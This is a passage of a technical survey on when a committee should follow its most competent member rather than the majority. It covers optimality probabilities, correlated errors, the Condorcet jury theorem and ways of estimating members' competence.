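By symmetry, the chance that a randomly chosen member's log-odds exceed those of one colleague is one half. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that if a quantity exceeds some level, the excess follows the same distribution as the quantity itself. So if the chosen member outweighs the first colleague, the chance that the excess also outweighs the next colleague is again one half. The chance of outweighing all n − 1 colleagues combined is therefore 1/2^(n − 1). Any of the n members could outweigh all the rest, and at most one can, so the chance that some member does is n/2^(n − 1). This result does not depend on the average level of skill.

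Support from the weakest members makes little difference to the expert's chance of outweighing the rest of the group. In a group of seven, the expert outweighs the six others in 10.9 per cent of panels. If the weakest member joins the expert, the two outweigh the other five in 13.1 per cent, and if the two weakest join, the three outweigh the other four in 20.5 per cent.

Simple majority rule becomes unlikely to be optimal at much smaller group sizes. Under the same distribution, Berend and Sapir put the probability that it is optimal for n = 2s + 1 members at C(n − 1, s)/(n² − 1)^s.

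| Members | Expert rule optimal | Simple majority rule optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.00018 |
| 9 | 0.035 | 0.0000017 |

To be optimal, the expert rule needs only one outstanding member, whereas simple majority rule needs nearly all the members to be almost equally good. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) states the requirement for simple majority rule as a set of inequalities between the members' weights. For a whole group, these reduce to the condition that the weakest possible majority must outweigh the strongest possible minority. In a group of five, ranked from strongest to weakest, the third, fourth and fifth members must together outweigh the first and second. Equivalently, the first member's lead over the third plus the second's lead over the fourth must be smaller than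 the fifth member's weight. A larger group has more such leads to add up, and its weakest member, whose weight must exceed their sum, tends to be weaker, so the members must be closer to equal as the group grows.

*Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reviews results for several distributions of competence. In a group of n members, the probability that the expert rule is optimal typically falls like cⁿ for some constant c below one, while the probability for simple majority rule falls much faster, like (c/n)ⁿ. Berend and Sapir prove that there are exceptions. If log-odds are uniform between zero and a fixed ceiling, no member can be far more competent than the rest, and the expert rule is optimal with probability 1/(n − 1)!, or only 0.042 for five members. Other distributions produce such extreme differences in competence that this probability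 approaches one as the group grows. Simple majority rule is more likely than usual to be optimal when many people have exactly the same competence. If a share s of the population does, the probability is at least sⁿ, because all n members come from that share with probability sⁿ.

### When most members are highly competent

Average competence is 0.75 under the uniform distribution. *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* (Berend and Sapir, 2002) replaces that distribution with a family that ranges from panels whose members are barely better than chance to panels whose members are almost always right. A single parameter α sets the density of competence p at 2α(2p − 1)^(α − 1) for p between one half and one. The distribution is uniform when α = 1, and a larger α makes high competence more common. Average competence is ½ + α/(2(α + 1)). The table gives the probability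 that each of the two rules is optimal in the paper's simulations, with the expert rule first in each pair.

| α | Average competence | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.23 / 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
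| 10 | 0.955 | 0.14 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.02 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.49 |

For five members, the expert rule and simple majority rule are equally likely to be optimal when α is about 1.815, which corresponds to an average competence of roughly 0.82. Above that level, simple majority rule is more likely to be optimal. When all members are highly competent, the product of the colleagues' odds soon exceeds any one member's odds. A member at 0.99 has odds of 99, while two colleagues at 0.95 have combined odds of 361. Among weak members, a moderate advantage is enough for one member to outweigh the others. A member at 0.70 has odds of 2.33, while two colleagues at 0.55 have combined odds of 1.49.

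Berend and Sapir's main result is that, for every α, the expert rule is far more likely than simple majority to be optimal in a sufficiently large group. This is correct but easy to overrate, because both rules may hardly ever be optimal. In their simulations with fifteen members and any α from 2 upwards, both probabilities round to zero.

### Hard cases and average accuracy

Berend and Sapir caution that an optimality probability measures a rule's worst case and does not show which rule is better. The worst case for the expert rule is the expert standing alone against everyone else. For simple majority rule on a committee of eleven, it is the six least competent members outvoting the five most competent. Such splits may be rare, and a rule that handles them badly may still be right almost all the time.

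If competences are uniformly distributed between one half and one, the best of n members has an average competence of ½ + n/(2(n + 1)), which is the average accuracy when that member decides alone. A member drawn at random is right with probability 0.75, independently of the others. Simple majority rule therefore has the same average accuracy as it would in a group whose members all have competence 0.75, which Condorcet's formula gives.

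| Members | Best member, on average | Simple majority, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.938 | 0.929 |
| 9 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| 15 | 0.969 | 0.983 |

In the smallest groups compared, the expert rule is on average three percentage points more accurate than simple majority rule. With nine members it is very slightly less accurate on average, even though it is at least forty-five times as likely to be optimal. Its probability of being optimal at that size is about 0.009, and simple majority rule's is no more than 0.0002, according to bounds in Berend and Sapir's 2006 review.

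In groups of five, the rules between the extremes do better than both. Averaged over the same uniform draws, the five intermediate rules are right with probabilities from 0.920 to 0.932, compared with 0.917 for the expert rule and 0.896 for simple majority rule. The balanced expert rule, with votes of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, also ranks first on this measure. To use it, a group needs to know only how its members rank in competence, but a mistaken ranking would change the comparison. *Ranking of decision rules with random power distribution* finds that, under certain assumptions, simple majority rule is the most accurate if influence is assigned regardless of skill.

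A group that avoids both the expert rule and simple majority rule is also less likely to make a bad choice. According to *A note on restricted majority rules*, Karotkin showed in 1993 that the least accurate of the potentially optimal rules is always a restricted majority rule. For five members, the worst choice is therefore always the expert rule, the majority of the best three or simple majority rule. The other four rules can be second-best or worse, but they can only tie for last.

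Whether the best member outperforms the majority on average depends on the members' skill as well as the group's size. With α = 0.5, where most members are only a little better than chance, the best of five is right with probability 0.857 on average and the majority with probability 0.790. With α = 10, where most are excellent, the best of five errs about once in a hundred decisions and the majority about once in eleven hundred. Both are close to perfect, but a group that makes thousands of decisions would notice the difference.

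Under the assumptions of an older comparison by Grofman and colleagues, majority rule appears to beat the best member only in larger groups when average competence is intermediate. They conclude the reverse, that it does so only in relatively small groups, though they add that the result needs some qualification. They assume that competence is normally distributed with variance m(1 − m)/N, where m is the average and N is the group size. If the average is 0.7, the best of three members has an expected competence of about 0.92, while the majority is right with probability 0.784. The two are almost equal at eleven members. At thirty-five, the majority is right with probability above 0.99, while the best member's expected competence has fallen to about 0.86 because the assumed variance shrinks as the group grows.

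## What shared errors do to each rule

All the accuracies so far assume that members err independently. If they don't, the expert rule is just as accurate, because it follows only one member. A majority is more accurate than its members only because some of them are right when others are wrong, which happens less often when they make the same mistakes. The log-odds weights in weighted majority rule are correct only if members err independently. Otherwise, a mistake that several members share is counted several times.

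The table shows how shared errors affect each rule on the panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The group keeps the same log-odds weights throughout. In the last row, the errors coincide in the way that most harms that column's rule.

| How the errors are related | Expert rule | Log-odds weights | Simple majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members err independently | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.877 |
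| The three weaker members always vote alike | 0.900 | 0.918 | 0.600 |
| The two strongest members always vote alike | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| Worst case for the rule | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.533 |

Three weaker members who always vote alike are a majority by themselves, so simple majority rule is then no better than one of them. The log-odds rule loses little accuracy, because these members only break ties between the two strongest. It does worst when the two strongest never err on the same question, and so disagree on 20 per cent of questions, and most of the weaker members are wrong on each of those questions.

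### The effective number of votes

The correlation r between two members measures how far they tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If K members with competence p err independently, the share of them who are right has variance p(1 − p)/K. If each pair has correlation r, the variance is 1 + (K − 1)r times as large. The share therefore varies as much as it would among

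K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent members, which is the effective number of votes. A hundred votes with a correlation of 0.3 vary like about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more members hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about numerical estimates: a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

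If the average correlation falls to zero as a group grows, the effective number has no upper limit. Lundberg reports in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions* that the political economist Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority's accuracy still approaches certainty in this case.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but does not by itself determine how often the majority is right. For example, two crowds of 101 can both consist of members with a competence of 0.72. In the first, each member is right with probability 0.84 on four-fifths of the questions and 0.24 on the rest. In the second, each member is right with probability 0.96 on half the questions and 0.48 on the rest. The correlation is 0.286 in both crowds, so each has an effective number of about 3.4. Yet the majority is right with probability 0.80 in the first crowd and about 0.67 in the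 second. As the crowds grow, these probabilities approach 0.8 and 0.5, because the majority of a large crowd nearly always errs on questions where each member is more likely wrong than right.

The effect of correlation depends on the model. Kaniovski (2008) proves one theorem in which positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy and negative correlation raises it, and another in which correlation makes no difference. When positive correlation lowers accuracy, enlarging the jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond that.

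### A source that misleads everyone

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, without letting them communicate. If the banks' balance sheets look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will make the same wrong forecast. A shared theory, or weather that gives everyone a headache, can have the same effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann apply the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if events are correlated without influencing one another, they have common causes and are independent once those causes are held fixed.

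A simple model shows how much this limits a crowd. Suppose that all its members read the same report, which points to the right option in 90 per cent of cases. Each member independently reads it correctly with probability 0.8. A member is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, since someone who misreads a misleading report picks the right option by luck. If M is the probability that most members read the report correctly, the majority is right with probability

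0.9M + 0.1(1 − M) = 0.1 + 0.8M.

The majority is then right with probability 0.817 for three members and 0.891 for eleven. If eleven members were each right with probability 0.74 and erred independently, their majority would be right with probability 0.959. When they all rely on the same report, a majority of any size can't exceed 0.9, because voting corrects members' misreadings of the report but not errors in the report itself.

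An expert with competence 0.92 who does not rely on the report is therefore more accurate than a crowd of any size. The group should follow this expert even against a unanimous crowd, since the odds that the crowd is right are at most 9 to 1 and the expert's are 11.5 to 1. If the weights were calculated as though members' errors were independent, any three members could overrule the expert. The expert's advantage depends on having other evidence, because someone who relied on the same report could not exceed 0.9, however skilfully they read it.

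The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the independence and competence assumptions of Condorcet's theorem. Members become independent once every influence they share is held fixed, but some combinations of influences will mislead most of them, so their competence does not always exceed one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence assumption with a weaker one. Across the circumstances that members may face together, competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. They prove that larger groups are then more accurate than smaller ones but not infallible. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the right option, plus half the probability that they favour neither. In the shared-report model, this limit is 0.9.

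Ladha proved a related theorem in 1993 for interchangeable voters, meaning that swapping any two members leaves every probability unchanged. Lundberg summarises the result as covering all such voters, which is too broad. Members of the crowd whose competence is 0.96 on half the questions and 0.48 on the rest are interchangeable, but a majority of 101 is right less often than one member alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an additional assumption is needed. That crowd violates Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition because competence is 0.02 below 0.5 on half the questions and never 0.02 above it.

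### When extra members do harm

If errors are independent, six members with competence 0.6 who all agree should overrule an expert with competence 0.9. But if the six always vote alike because they follow one source, they overrule the expert every time they disagree with the expert. The panel's accuracy is then 0.600 under both log-odds weights and simple majority rule, compared with 0.900 under the expert rule. Lundberg proves more generally that, for any expert and any lower level of competence above one half shared by the other members, some number of those members and some pattern of dependence will make the group less accurate than the expert if it treats the votes as independent.

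The harm comes from ignoring the dependence between members' errors. A group that knows exactly how those errors are related can never do worse than its best member, since it can always choose to follow that member. In Lundberg's symmetric model, such a group with an expert of competence 0.9 therefore favours the wrong option with probability at most 0.1. The votes leave it undecided with probability at most 0.2, because a group that tossed a coin in those cases would be wrong half the time. Both limits hold for any group size and any pattern of dependence.

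Extra members may not help even when a group accounts for dependence, as another of Lundberg's examples shows. In it, all possible cases lie along a line from 0 to 1. The first member is right from 0 to 0.6, the last from 0.4 to 1, and the others on stretches of the same length spaced evenly between these two. Each member has competence 0.6, and so does the majority, whatever the group's size, because it is right exactly when the middle member is. Any particular split of the votes is as likely when one option is right as when the other is, so even a group that understands the dependence learns nothing from a split vote.

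Few groups could know in such detail how their members' errors are related. Ten members can be right or wrong in 1,024 combinations, and the group would need the probability of each. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, assume instead that a decision maker knows how reliable each source is but nothing about how the sources are correlated. They look for the strategy with the highest average payoff under the least favourable correlation. With two possible states of the world and two actions, that strategy is to use the best single source and ignore the rest.

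Suppose an expert is right with probability 0.9, and a weaker member copies the expert's vote but reverses it at random 37.5 per cent of the time. The weaker member is right with probability 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6, but their vote adds no information to the expert's. A group that knows only its members' competences cannot rule out that all the weaker members vote this way, so no rule can guarantee a probability of being right above 0.9.

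The theorem also covers sources that are good at different things. De Oliveira and colleagues consider a treatment that is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu. The two diseases are equally likely. A cough occurs in 90 per cent of Covid cases and 50 per cent of flu cases, and a fever occurs in 50 per cent of Covid cases and 10 per cent of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough yields ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient on average, and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5. No strategy that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. With more than two actions, however, the best guarantee may require several sources, each used for the comparison it is best at.

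This guarantee is a strong argument for the expert rule when a group knows nothing about how its members' errors are related. If the errors are largely independent, however, the expert rule can be less accurate than weighted majority. On the panel of five, its accuracy is 0.900, compared with 0.927 for weighted majority. The argument also assumes that the group knows who its best member is.

*Bounds on the competence of a homogeneous jury* (2012) finds that a large jury of equally and modestly competent members may do worse than a coin-tosser under simple majority rule. In the worst case, all the jurors are right whenever the majority is right, but almost half are still right when it is wrong. If the majority of a very large jury is right with probability P, the jurors' average competence is then p = P + ½(1 − P), so P = 2p − 1. When p is 0.6, the majority is right with a probability of only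 0.2.

### Errors that offset one another

Dependence can also help a group. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each independently right with probability q. If q = 0.9, each voter's competence is 0.6, because each has a two-thirds chance of being one of the voters who are right with probability 0.9. The majority is right only if both of those voters are right, which has probability 0.81, compared with 0.648 for a majority of three independent voters with competence 0.6. The correlation is −0.375, so the effective number of votes is twelve.

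If all three agree, they must be wrong, because one of them is always wrong. The group should therefore follow a two-to-one majority but reject a unanimous vote. This raises the group's accuracy to 0.82. No weighted majority rule can do this, since an option that wins with two votes also wins with three. Shapley and Grofman call a rule that rejects unanimous votes non-monotonic, because an extra vote for an option can make it lose. They prove that when members are interchangeable, weighted voting is optimal only if every possible majority is more likely to be right than wrong.

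Their other example has nine voters in three districts, each a trio of this kind. The districts err independently. The table gives the probability of a right decision for average competences of 0.6 and 0.5.

| Rule | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all nine voters | 0.886 | 0.534 |
| Majority of one district, ignoring the other six voters | 0.810 | 0.563 |
| Majority within each district, then majority of districts | 0.905 | 0.593 |
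| The same, but reversing any unanimous district | 0.914 | 0.684 |

(For the last entry, Shapley and Grofman print 0.718, but their rule gives 0.684.)

Voting by districts is more accurate than polling all nine members because it limits how much one district can affect the result. Suppose two districts vote two to one for the right option and the third is unanimously wrong. The right option gets only four of the nine votes but wins two of the three districts. At a competence of 0.5, even consulting a single district is more accurate than polling everyone.

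For larger groups, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs, so that errors are correlated within blocs but not between them. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, then treats the bloc as one voter with a log-odds weight based on its accuracy. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even if blocs are slightly correlated. In the model of the shared report, the whole crowd becomes a single voter with competence of at most 0.9. The method can still discard information. For example, a unanimous district is certainly wrong, so the nine voters should choose the opposite option however the other districts vote. This raises their accuracy to 0.915 when competence is 0.6 and to 0.710 when it is 0.5.

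Lundberg gives a more extreme case, in which three members, each no more accurate than a coin toss, can together identify the right option with certainty. The number of votes for A is always odd when A is right and even when B is right. The votes of any two members are uncorrelated, so pairwise correlations don't reveal this pattern. A majority vote would be right only a quarter of the time. The group can benefit only if it knows the pattern, and Lundberg sees no obvious way for a society to find or create one.

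### Diversity and the Hong–Page theorem

People who use different evidence and methods are less likely to make the same mistakes, which is the main statistical argument for diverse groups. Negatively correlated errors help even more, but large groups can't have much negative correlation. The variance of the vote share cannot be negative, so the average correlation among K members is at least −1/(K − 1). This minimum is −0.5 for three members and −0.01 for 101.

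A theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 is often cited for the claim that diversity matters more than ability. It concerns a search for the best solution to a problem, not a vote. Each member of a team improves a solution until stuck, and then another member continues from there. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, but that every inferior solution has some solver who can improve it. Under these and some further assumptions, a large enough random team from a large enough pool will almost certainly outperform an equally large team of the pool's individually best solvers. This is because a very large pool contains many copies of the best solver, who all get stuck in the same places, whereas the random team contains somebody who can continue.

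The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial, because its assumptions nearly amount to its conclusion. She also argued that the random teams in their computer experiments succeeded because of random selection, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the role of diversity in a 2019 reply.

Even if Singer is right, the theorem has little bearing on whether a majority should overrule an expert. Its best solvers do badly because they are copies of one another, an extreme form of shared error. The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution once somebody finds it. When a group votes between two options, nobody can check the answer this way, and a member who has found the right one may be outvoted.

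## When it is uncertain who is competent

Unlike simple majority rule, the expert rule and log-odds weights require a group to know something about its members' competence.

Suppose a panel has one member with competence 0.9 and four with competence 0.6. If the group knows who the expert is, that member should decide alone, because odds of 9 exceed the others' combined odds of 1.5⁴ = 5.06. The group is then right with probability 0.900, compared with 0.786 under simple majority rule. If the group instead picks the right person with probability q, its accuracy under the expert rule is

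0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.3q,

which exceeds 0.786 only when q is above 0.62.

### Finding the expert with a test

One way to find the expert is to give all five members the same test and follow the top scorer, breaking ties at random. On a three-question test, the expert gets full marks with probability 0.729, but each colleague does so with probability 0.216, so ties are common. An expert with full marks is chosen with probability 0.652. These cases contribute 0.475 to the chance of finding the expert, and cases in which the expert misses at least one question add 0.033, for a total of 0.508.

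The last column of the table shows the accuracy of the more cautious balanced expert rule, with the top scorer in the expert's place.

| Test questions | Chance of finding the expert | Accuracy if the top scorer decides | Accuracy if four objectors can overrule the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 0.20 | 0.660 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.752 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
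| 10 | 0.83 | 0.850 | 0.854 |

The expert rule needs a test of at least five questions to beat simple majority rule on this panel, since a group using four questions identifies the expert only 59 per cent of the time. The balanced expert rule needs at least four questions to beat simple majority. It is one percentage point less accurate than the expert rule if the group has identified the expert, and seven points more accurate if the group has picked someone else. It is the best of the three rules when the chance of identifying the expert is between 0.52 and 0.88, although the expert rule would be optimal if the group knew its members' competences.

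### Turning a record into a weight

A group can also use the test to weight every vote. If a member has answered k of m questions correctly, the obvious estimate of their competence is p̂ = k/m. Putting this estimate into the log-odds formula gives ln[p̂/(1 − p̂)], which Berend and Kontorovich call the plug-in weight.

A perfect record makes this weight infinite. On a three-question test, at least one of the four weaker members gets full marks 62 per cent of the time and can then outvote everyone with an imperfect record. If two members with perfect records disagree, the sum of the weights is undefined, and Berend and Kontorovich count the decision as an error.

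For members with short records, Berend and Kontorovich propose the weight p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the member's estimated competence. This is nearly proportional to the log-odds when competence is close to one half. The weight can't exceed one half, which limits the harm from a lucky streak but also keeps the group from taking full advantage of an outstanding member. Suppose a member who never errs sits with two colleagues whose competence is slightly above 0.75. Even if the group knows all three competences, the colleagues' combined weight is slightly above one half, so they outvote the infallible member when both are wrong, which happens in about one in sixteen decisions. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that a group with known competences can lose at most one sixteenth in accuracy by using these weights instead of log-odds.

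Plug-in weights become more reliable as records grow, but the formal guarantees require very long records. Berend and Kontorovich's theorem guarantees with probability 0.95 that all five weights on the panel are within 0.4 of the true log-odds if the expert's record covers about 7,700 questions and each colleague's covers about 1,900. A normal approximation suggests that a few hundred would be enough. Berend and Kontorovich also give a check that a group can run on the records alone, using the small-sample weights if the check fails. This panel is too weak for the check to help. If the records reflect the members' true competences, the panel passes only when the resulting upper limit on the probability of error is above 1, and therefore uninformative.

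The third approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how competence varies before anyone has seen a record. Berend and Kontorovich use a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which acts like an earlier test with α right answers and β wrong ones. The weight is then

ln[(α + k)/(β + m − k)].

This weight is the log-odds that the member will be right on the next question, given both the prior and the record. It stays finite even after a perfect record. If competences follow the prior, no other rule is right more often on average. Berend and Kontorovich could not calculate how often the rule is right and left this as an open problem.

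With α = 6 and β = 4, for example, the group initially assumes that every member has competence 0.6, so all the weights are 0.405 and the group follows simple majority rule. If the expert then answers five out of five questions correctly and the others each answer three, the expert's weight rises to 1.012 while the others' stay at 0.405, which gives the balanced expert rule. If the expert has answered 36 out of 40 correctly and the others 24 each, the expert's weight is 1.658 against the others' combined 1.622, so the group follows the expert rule and the expert decides alone.

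A poor prior can make the group's decisions worse. If α = β = 1, the prior treats every competence between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A member who answers only one of three questions correctly then has a weight of −0.405, so the group counts that member's vote in favour of the other option. Members with competence 0.6 get at most one question right on 35 per cent of such tests. If the group has good reason to think that nobody is worse than a coin-tosser, it should use a prior that reflects this.

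Berend and Kontorovich compared the three kinds of weight in simulated panels of five. They first chose competences for which weights of p − ½ lose as much accuracy as possible. On that panel, plug-in weights were the most accurate once members had records of about 13 questions. They then drew competences uniformly between 0 and 1. Plug-in weights now needed about 60 questions to overtake the small-sample weights, and the Bayesian weights, whose prior matched the draws, were best throughout. Simple majority rule was right only half the time in this second simulation, because the members' average competence was ½.

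### Why no rule is best for every panel

When competences are unknown, no rule is best for every possible panel, even if it uses the group's records. Suppose a panel of five has one expert, either Anna or Ben, and the other four members have competence 0.6. If Anna is the expert, any rule that sometimes departs from her advice is less accurate than always following her. Every test result is possible on that panel, including one in which Anna fails and Ben gets full marks, so the optimal rule for it must ignore the test and always follow Anna. But if Ben is the expert, that rule is right with probability only 0.6.

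A group must therefore accept some loss on some panels, and a prior specifies which panels matter most. If the group makes many decisions and learns the outcomes, it can get guarantees without a prior, but they apply to its record over time, not to any single decision.

### What a group can believe about its own accuracy

*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the accuracy a group expects, based on its estimates of members' competence, with the accuracy it achieves. The estimates are unbiased if the true competence of members with the same estimate averages out to that estimate. For example, some members estimated at 0.7 may be at 0.6 and others at 0.8. If the true competences also vary independently, the group is on average exactly as accurate as it expects to be.

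The group's estimates of its members' competence determine how it responds to every pattern of votes. With those responses fixed, its accuracy changes linearly with any one member's competence, so deviations above and below the estimate cancel out on average. Suppose a group estimates the competence of all three of its members at 0.7, while each member's true competence is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The group expects its majority to be right with probability 0.784, which is also the majority's average accuracy.

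Knowing the true competences would still help. The group could then follow a lone member at 0.9, for instance, and its average accuracy would rise to 0.859. Bai and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss. If each competence lies within δᵢ of its estimate p̂ᵢ, and the group expects accuracy A, the loss is at most

(1 − A) × [1 − ∏(1 − ½ × δᵢ/(1 − p̂ᵢ))].

For the group of three, this limit is 0.152, about twice the actual loss of 0.075. If each member's competence is instead either 0.65 or 0.75, the loss is zero, because simple majority rule is optimal for every combination. In the simulations, adding members made little difference to the loss.

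Raw test scores are unbiased in the usual statistical sense that a member's average score over many tests equals that member's competence, but they do not meet this definition of unbiased. A group that selects its top scorer is selecting partly for luck. On the five-question test, the panel's top scorer gets 94 per cent of the questions right on average but has an average competence of only 0.79. A group that treats the top score as the scorer's competence will therefore greatly overrate its own accuracy. Bayesian estimates avoid this error if the prior is right.

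Bai and colleagues also suggest that overestimating competence does more harm than underestimating it, based on one numerical example with four members. On the panel of five, which error does more harm depends on whose competence the group misjudges. Overestimating the expert does no harm, since the expert should decide anyway, but underestimating the expert at 0.6 reduces accuracy from 0.900 to 0.786. Overestimating a weak member at 0.99 lets that member decide and reduces accuracy to 0.600, whereas treating a weak member as no better than a coin toss changes nothing.

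### Judging competence without knowing the answers

Often nobody can check whether past decisions were correct, so a group has only the votes to go on. In *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) describe a method they attribute to Eyal Baharad and colleagues (2012), among others. The group estimates each member's competence from how often they agree with the majority, then revises the voting weights as more votes come in.

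The simplest version of this would fail on the panel of five. The expert agrees with the majority on 79 per cent of questions, and each weaker member does so on 70 per cent. These frequencies rank the members correctly but greatly understate the gap in competence between the expert and the others. Log-odds weights calculated from them are 1.33 for the expert and 0.86 for each of the others, so any three members still outvote the other two. The group therefore continues to decide by simple majority, and the next round of votes produces the same frequencies.

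Agreement between pairs of members is more informative. If two members with competences p and s err independently, they agree with probability A = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s), which can be rewritten as

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2s − 1).

The expert agrees with each weaker member 58 per cent of the time, and two weaker members agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. For the expert, (2p − 1)² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, which gives a competence of 0.9 without checking any answers.

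This calculation has three weaknesses. The frequencies differ by only six percentage points, and after a hundred decisions each has a standard error of about five points. A competence of 0.1 for the expert and 0.4 for the others would produce the same frequencies, so the group must assume that its members are mostly better than chance. The method also assumes independence. If three of the weaker members always copy the same source, they are always in the majority, and a group that measures competence by agreement will conclude that they are never wrong.

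### Members who rate one another

In another method that Abramowitz and Mattei mention, from Grofman and Feld (1983), members rate one another, and ratings from highly rated members count for more. Google's PageRank algorithm similarly ranks web pages by links from other highly ranked pages. The result depends on the scale of the ratings. If everyone correctly rates all members, including themselves, at 0.9 for the expert and 0.6 for each of the rest, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6 and produce the same decisions as simple majority rule. If they rate one another by log-odds, the expert decides.

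Abramowitz and Mattei instead separate the judges, who set the weights, from the experts, who vote. Each judge also has a level of competence, and rates an expert by how often the two would agree. Because judges err too, a competent judge's estimate of a competent expert's competence is always too close to one half. A judge of competence 0.6 rates an expert of competence 0.9 at 0.58, and an expert of competence 0.6 at 0.52.

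*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example in which a judge rates five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy is highest, at 0.900, when the best expert decides alone, while simple majority rule gives 0.816. The judge would need a competence above 0.962 to choose the optimal weights. A judge with a competence of 0.6 chooses weights under which the best expert decides unless all four others disagree, but accuracy only falls to 0.898. Even a judge who is barely better than chance ranks the experts correctly and can tell which of them are worse than chance.

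This result is less encouraging than it looks. The model includes the judge's bias, but the judge in it knows the exact probability of agreeing with each expert. A real judge has to estimate that probability from a limited number of votes, and could easily miss the difference between 0.58 and 0.52.

Averaging several judges' estimates does not remove the bias if every judge is better than chance and estimates competence from agreement, because all of them then underestimate a competent expert. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that averaging the judges' log-odds weights gives the optimal weights if, for each expert, the geometric mean of the judges' estimated odds equals the expert's true odds. Abramowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when this condition would hold. In their simulations with competences spread uniformly from about one half to one, adding a judge to five voters raised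 accuracy from 0.897 to 0.936, and adding up to nine more judges made no noticeable difference.

If the judge must be one of the voters, the group loses a vote. With five people from the same distribution, four voters and a judge are right with probability 0.913, which is still better than five equal votes. But when competences were uniform over other ranges, appointing a single judge reduced accuracy in almost all cases. If the range extends below one half, the judge may be worse than chance and would then give every expert a weight with the wrong sign. Appointing a judge worked better under other distributions, except when most people were already very competent.

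A negative weight is useful only if the member keeps voting the same way. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that members who learn that their weight is negative might reverse their votes. Bai and colleagues add that a malicious member could exploit a negative weight by voting correctly, and recommend ignoring anyone with an estimated competence below one half. In Abramowitz and Mattei's simulations with ten judges and five experts, ruling out negative weights moderately reduced accuracy. Giving each judge the same total number of points to distribute reduced it only slightly.

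### Whether a large crowd can be presumed competent

People sometimes cite Condorcet's theorem as a reason to trust the majority in a large electorate, where no one can test every voter. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem or the Miracle of Aggregation*, calculates how likely this trust is to be justified before anyone has evidence about the voters. He draws each voter's competence independently from the same distribution. If its mean is one half, favouring neither competence nor incompetence, the probability that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the electorate grows is zero. That probability is one if the mean is above one half, and if the mean is below one half, the majority is almost sure to end up wrong.

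When the mean is exactly one half, some crowds have an average competence slightly above one half and others slightly below. This difference shrinks as the crowd grows, but at the same rate as the random variation in the vote share, so it never comes to dominate that variation. If competences are uniform between 0 and 1, the majority's accuracy is between 0.24 and 0.76 in about two thirds of very large crowds and above 0.9 in only 3.5 per cent. A minority of perfectly informed voters does not change this if the mean is still one half. If 30 per cent of voters are always right, for example, the other 70 per cent must have an average competence of about 0.29, which cancels out the informed votes.

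The result depends heavily on the prior. Raising the mean from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the probability from zero to one, and nobody without evidence could be sure that the mean is exactly 0.50. Romaniega Sancho also treats voters' competences as independent draws, so knowing the competence of a thousand voters doesn't help predict that of the next. In practice, a hard question or misleading news affects many voters at once. He notes that if all voters share one competence, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability is one half. More generally, if the mean itself is uncertain and equally likely to be above or below one half, a very large crowd is as likely to be almost always right as almost always wrong. The calculation therefore supports the claim that a majority's competence needs evidence, but not the stronger claim that majorities are incompetent.

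The theorem also concerns crowds that grow without limit. With a mean competence of 0.51, the majority of 101 voters has only about a 0.58 probability of being right.

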